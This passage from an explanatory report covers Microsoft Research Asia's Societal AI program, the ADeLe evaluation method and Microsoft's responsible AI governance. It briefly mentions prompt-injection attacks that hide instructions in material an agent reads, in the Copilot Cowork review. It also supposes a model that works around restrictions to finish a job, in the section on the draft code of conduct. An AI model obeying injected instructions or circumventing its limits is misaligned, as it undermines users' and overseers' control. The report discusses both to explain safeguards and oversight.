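The ADeLe predictor and the language model were equally good at telling success from failure on familiar tasks, but the predictor took four seconds to train for each model, not counting the ratings, while the language model took 300 hours. ADeLe did better on unfamiliar material, which the 2023 paper had wanted evaluation to handle. Its accuracy still fell there, most of all for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. The shortage has surely become a bigger problem, because the strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, is now old. The scales have no upper limit, so researchers can add harder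 questions without starting again.

GPT-4o rated the questions, so the ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. Any such effect is probably small, because GPT-4o was the most predictable model by only a narrow margin, at 0.88 on familiar tasks compared with 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B.

ADeLe also avoids much of an older criticism of using psychometrics on AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objected to building AI systems to pass human tests, because the developers, in effect, solve the problems instead of the AI. It recommended using the principles of psychometrics to design new tests, which is roughly what ADeLe does. But it also argued that tests of general ability should leave out accumulated knowledge and measure how well a system learns new skills. ADeLe measures knowledge, though on separate scales that a reader can ignore.

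The case for human-inspired measurement is stronger here than in Value Compass because researchers can check whether the ability scores predict which questions a model answers correctly, whereas they have no similar answer key for a model's values.

### What happened to ADeLe in 2026

The study has since appeared in *Nature*, and Microsoft Research publicised it on 1 April 2026 in a blog post, *ADeLe* (2026). The post says that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to come from the 0.88 and 0.87 in the 2025 version, which are AUROC scores, not percentages of correct predictions, and are for new questions from familiar tasks. On new tasks the scores were 0.85 and 0.84. Unless the *Nature* version has a new measurement, the post overstates the method's performance.

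Microsoft and Cambridge also credit the work differently. Microsoft Research's *ADeLe* attributes the method to Microsoft researchers working with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says that the University of Cambridge led the study. The 2025 version has 25 authors, four of whom gave MSRA as an affiliation. These four include Xie and the first author, Lexin Zhou, who also listed Cambridge and Valencia. Jindong Wang, the former MSRA researcher, was by then at William & Mary. ADeLe is best described as a joint project in which the program took part.

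*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (February 2026) draws on ADeLe's questions and ratings. The paper is about measuring the propensities of AI systems, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do. Values are a kind of propensity, so this work could eventually give Value Compass a firmer basis.

### The less studied questions

It is harder to tell how much the team has published on the rest of the agenda. Microsoft Research's project page formally links only two publications, the white paper and one that is probably the *Nature* paper. It leaves out even *Value Compass Benchmarks*, so the team may have published papers on other agenda questions that the page doesn't list.

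According to the page, the team is also "exploring" human-AI collaboration, interpretability, AI's impact on society and personalised AI. The wording suggests that this work is at an earlier stage. The research on cultural values and the lab's earlier work on bias partly cover fairness.

The team itself seems to have published the least on the four questions about AI's effects. The projects on jobs and regulation listed on the page belong to the program's outside collaborators. The team has done more on social science methods, through its simulations of human behaviour. On thinking and learning, Xie said in the podcast that the lab had worked with sociologists on how AI affects education, but did not name a study.

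## How does the program fit into Microsoft's responsible AI work?

Societal AI studies responsible AI but has no known role in deciding what Microsoft releases. Other parts of the company write the rules, review products and test models. Microsoft has said that research from Microsoft Research Asia influenced its wider approach to responsible AI, but gave no example. The lab is also in an awkward political position because it belongs to an American company and began in Beijing.

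Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on 1 September 2026, gives the fullest account of the company's responsible AI system. Microsoft is the only source for the report's figures.

### The principles and the Standard

Microsoft has six AI principles. On the report's web page, Microsoft shows fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness resting on the other two, transparency and accountability. A short statement explains each principle, such as "AI systems should be understandable" for transparency.

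The principles are too general for an engineer to follow, so Microsoft turns them into requirements in an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The company wrote the first version in 2019, updated it in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. It has since rebuilt the whole Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams.

The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including models, platforms on which customers build their own systems, and finished applications. Some of its requirements apply to every product of a given type, and others apply only in particular situations, such as those involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public.

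The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of these special requirements, covers long, personal conversations with AI. It requires developers to prevent human-like behaviour and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. The program's CompanionX project studies empathetic agents, a subject close to what this policy restricts, although Microsoft doesn't connect the two.

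### Who oversees, reviews and tests

Several bodies apply the Standard. Microsoft describes their work as follows.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the whole effort at quarterly meetings. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead it. |
| Office of Responsible AI | Guides teams whose products could do serious harm, and studies new capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover. |
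| Product teams | Identify, measure and reduce the risks of their own products, with help from "responsible AI champions" among their colleagues. |
| AI Red Team | Attacks new, high-impact systems to find weaknesses. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025. |
| Microsoft Security Response Center | Investigates problems that people report. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. |

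Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the company's board. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, signed the 2026 report's foreword. Older descriptions of Microsoft's system include Aether, an advisory committee on AI ethics. The 2026 report doesn't mention Aether, so Aether has probably lost its central role, though it may still exist.

A product needs a "Sensitive Use" review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, along with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

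Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, shows how the process works. Its ability to act for the user triggered a Sensitive Use review. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, which included harmful content, inaccuracy, and attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The product team then tested for these risks and added safeguards. For example, users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they gave permission in their original instructions. Microsoft offered Cowork through an early-access program in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

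### A research program without authority over products

Microsoft's account of that review doesn't mention any research lab, and Societal AI belongs to a different part of the company. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists "AI and society" as one of the lab's five main areas of research, and the program fits within that area.

No available document gives the program power to approve, delay or test a product. In Microsoft Research's podcast on the white paper, Xie said he hoped the paper would be useful first to AI researchers and social scientists, and then to policymakers and industry leaders. He described frameworks, examples and questions about governance, which others are free to use or ignore.

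The program may influence Microsoft's responsible AI work without having authority over it. Microsoft Research said the lab's early studies of privacy, fairness and transparency informed the company's approach, but it named no policy, product or decision that had changed as a result.

Xie's 2022 slides include the lab's research on these subjects, such as GIME, a 2021 method for explaining how a model behaves across a whole dataset. Checking a separate explanation for every prediction would take too long, so the user chooses how many explanations to read. GIME divides the data into that many groups and describes the model's behaviour in each with a simple formula. This could help a product team check a model, but Xie did not name a team that had used it.

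All the lab's own papers on the slides are from 2021 or 2022, so none could have shaped the first version of the Standard in 2019. They could have informed later versions, and the lab may have done relevant earlier work that isn't on the slides.

There is better evidence that Microsoft's AI principles influenced the lab than the reverse. Xie presented the principles before describing any of the lab's research, and then introduced the work on explanation with "AI systems should be understandable", the company's own wording for its transparency principle. By 2022, at least, the principles were shaping how the lab presented its research.

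### Looking for the program's influence

The 2026 transparency report describes the research behind Microsoft's policies and tests, but it doesn't mention MSRA, Societal AI, Value Compass or ADeLe. None of its 103 endnotes cites the white paper or either project. No other available source names a Microsoft product group that uses ADeLe or Value Compass.

The omission matters more because Microsoft does credit another research group for very similar work. Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center also uses social science to improve the measurement of AI. Its researchers study whether tests measure what they are meant to, which was a main concern of the MSRA team's 2023 psychometrics paper. The center's researchers found serious problems with common measures of how well models resist attack, and with using one AI model to judge another's answers. Value Compass also relies on AI judges,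 but Microsoft doesn't say whether the center examined it.

Microsoft says its approach to developing automated tests draws on the center's framework, as does ASSERT, a free testing tool it released in June 2026. A developer gives ASSERT a written rule, for example that an agent must ask before taking certain actions. The tool breaks the rule into specific behaviours, generates test cases, runs them on the AI system and scores the results against the rule. Developers can use it through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications.

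Nothing comparable links Societal AI to a product. The closest connections are indirect:

- Microsoft funds twelve outside projects on AI agents, and one of their topics is "cultural misalignment". The scheme builds on Accelerating Foundation Models Research, which Xie's profile also advertised, but Microsoft doesn't say that Xie's team is involved.
- Microsoft is helping to develop safety tests for different languages and cultures, initially for six places in Asia. This is close to the program's interests. The report describes collaborators in India and East Africa but doesn't mention the Beijing team.
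- The company has added outside benchmarks to its internal testing platform without naming them. ADeLe or Value Compass could be among them, but the listed subjects, such as biology and hazardous content, don't suggest either.

The report covers mainly one year and can't include everything, so the omission doesn't prove that the program has had no influence. The lab's researchers may have advised colleagues informally, and some may have been among the 80 employees who worked on the new Standard. The research plausibly contributed something, but Microsoft's claim remains unsupported because there is no public evidence of what it contributed.

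### Diverse values and human control

The program's first research question is how to align AI with diverse human values. In September 2026, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. This newer document starts from a different priority, putting human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must let people shut it down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

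These priorities are partly compatible. The program's agenda also includes keeping AI controllable, and Microsoft already explains its accountability principle by asking how people can be "accountable and in control". Research on diverse values is largely about what a model should do when people want different things, while the draft code focuses more on who has the final say when a model and a person disagree.

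The difficulty is that the draft code fixes the order in advance, putting human control first for everyone. Users of Value Compass set their own weights, so no value has to come first. If a user cares about achievement above all and wants a job finished whatever it takes, a model matched to that user's values might look for a way around a restriction, while a model that followed the code would leave the job unfinished. There is good reason to prefer the second model, because an unfinished job is easier to correct than a system that ignores its limits.

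But "human control" doesn't specify which humans should be in control. A user, an employer and a government may give conflicting instructions, and people in different countries may disagree about whose instructions should count. The program's work on cultural differences could help, at least by showing where people disagree.

No source says that Xie's team contributed to the draft. As of September 2026, Microsoft had not used the draft to train models. It planned to revise the draft and then use it to guide development from 2027.

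### Between the United States and China

Microsoft has kept the lab while other parts of its business in China have shrunk. The retreat has affected at least 15 branch offices in five years, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* (August 2026). The article also reports that in 2010, when Google was preparing to leave China over censorship and cyberattacks, Bill Gates and Microsoft's then chief executive, Steve Ballmer, suggested that Google was overreacting.

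US lawmakers have put pressure on the lab itself. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*, Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned Microsoft that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI for "evil techno-totalitarian purposes". Senator Josh Hawley urged Congress to "block partnerships like this".

In January 2024 the New York Times article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* reported that people at Microsoft had raised the idea of closing or moving the lab, but that the company's leaders supported keeping it in China. The article attributed this to four unnamed people. Microsoft was also opening an outpost of the lab in Vancouver and moving some researchers there from China. Two people described the outpost as a backup in case more researchers needed to leave.

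Peter Lee, who leads Microsoft Research, responded that the company was "as committed as ever to the lab" and that there had been "no discussion or advocacy to close" it. Lee and the unnamed sources disagree on whether anyone had suggested closing the lab, but they agree that Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep it.

Microsoft also told the newspaper that it had set up guardrails to keep the lab's researchers away from politically sensitive work. No source reports that these limits have affected Societal AI, though a program on values, law and society might seem especially exposed to them.

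In May 2024, Microsoft offered some of its staff in China the chance to move abroad. The South China Morning Post (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that 700 to 800 people received the offer, most of them working on machine learning. Microsoft told the state-run China Daily that the offer affected only "a small number of employees" and that those who stayed could keep their jobs. The report doesn't say how many of them, if any, worked at MSRA.

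Microsoft Research Asia began in Beijing and was still operating there in September 2026, when it also listed sites in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. The Singapore lab marked its first anniversary that month, and Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026) described its work with government, universities and industry. Having sites in four countries should make the organisation less dependent on any one government, whether or not Microsoft intended this.

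According to Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026), Qi Zhang became chairman of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group on 28 September, after Yongdong Wang retired. Zhang's earlier teams had worked with MSRA to turn research into products.

It is less clear who was running the lab itself. In September 2026, the lab's page listed only Samir Mittal, a vice president of research and development, under "Leadership", but Microsoft Research still described Lidong Zhou as managing director. Microsoft may have been changing the lab's leadership, or one of its pages may have been out of date.
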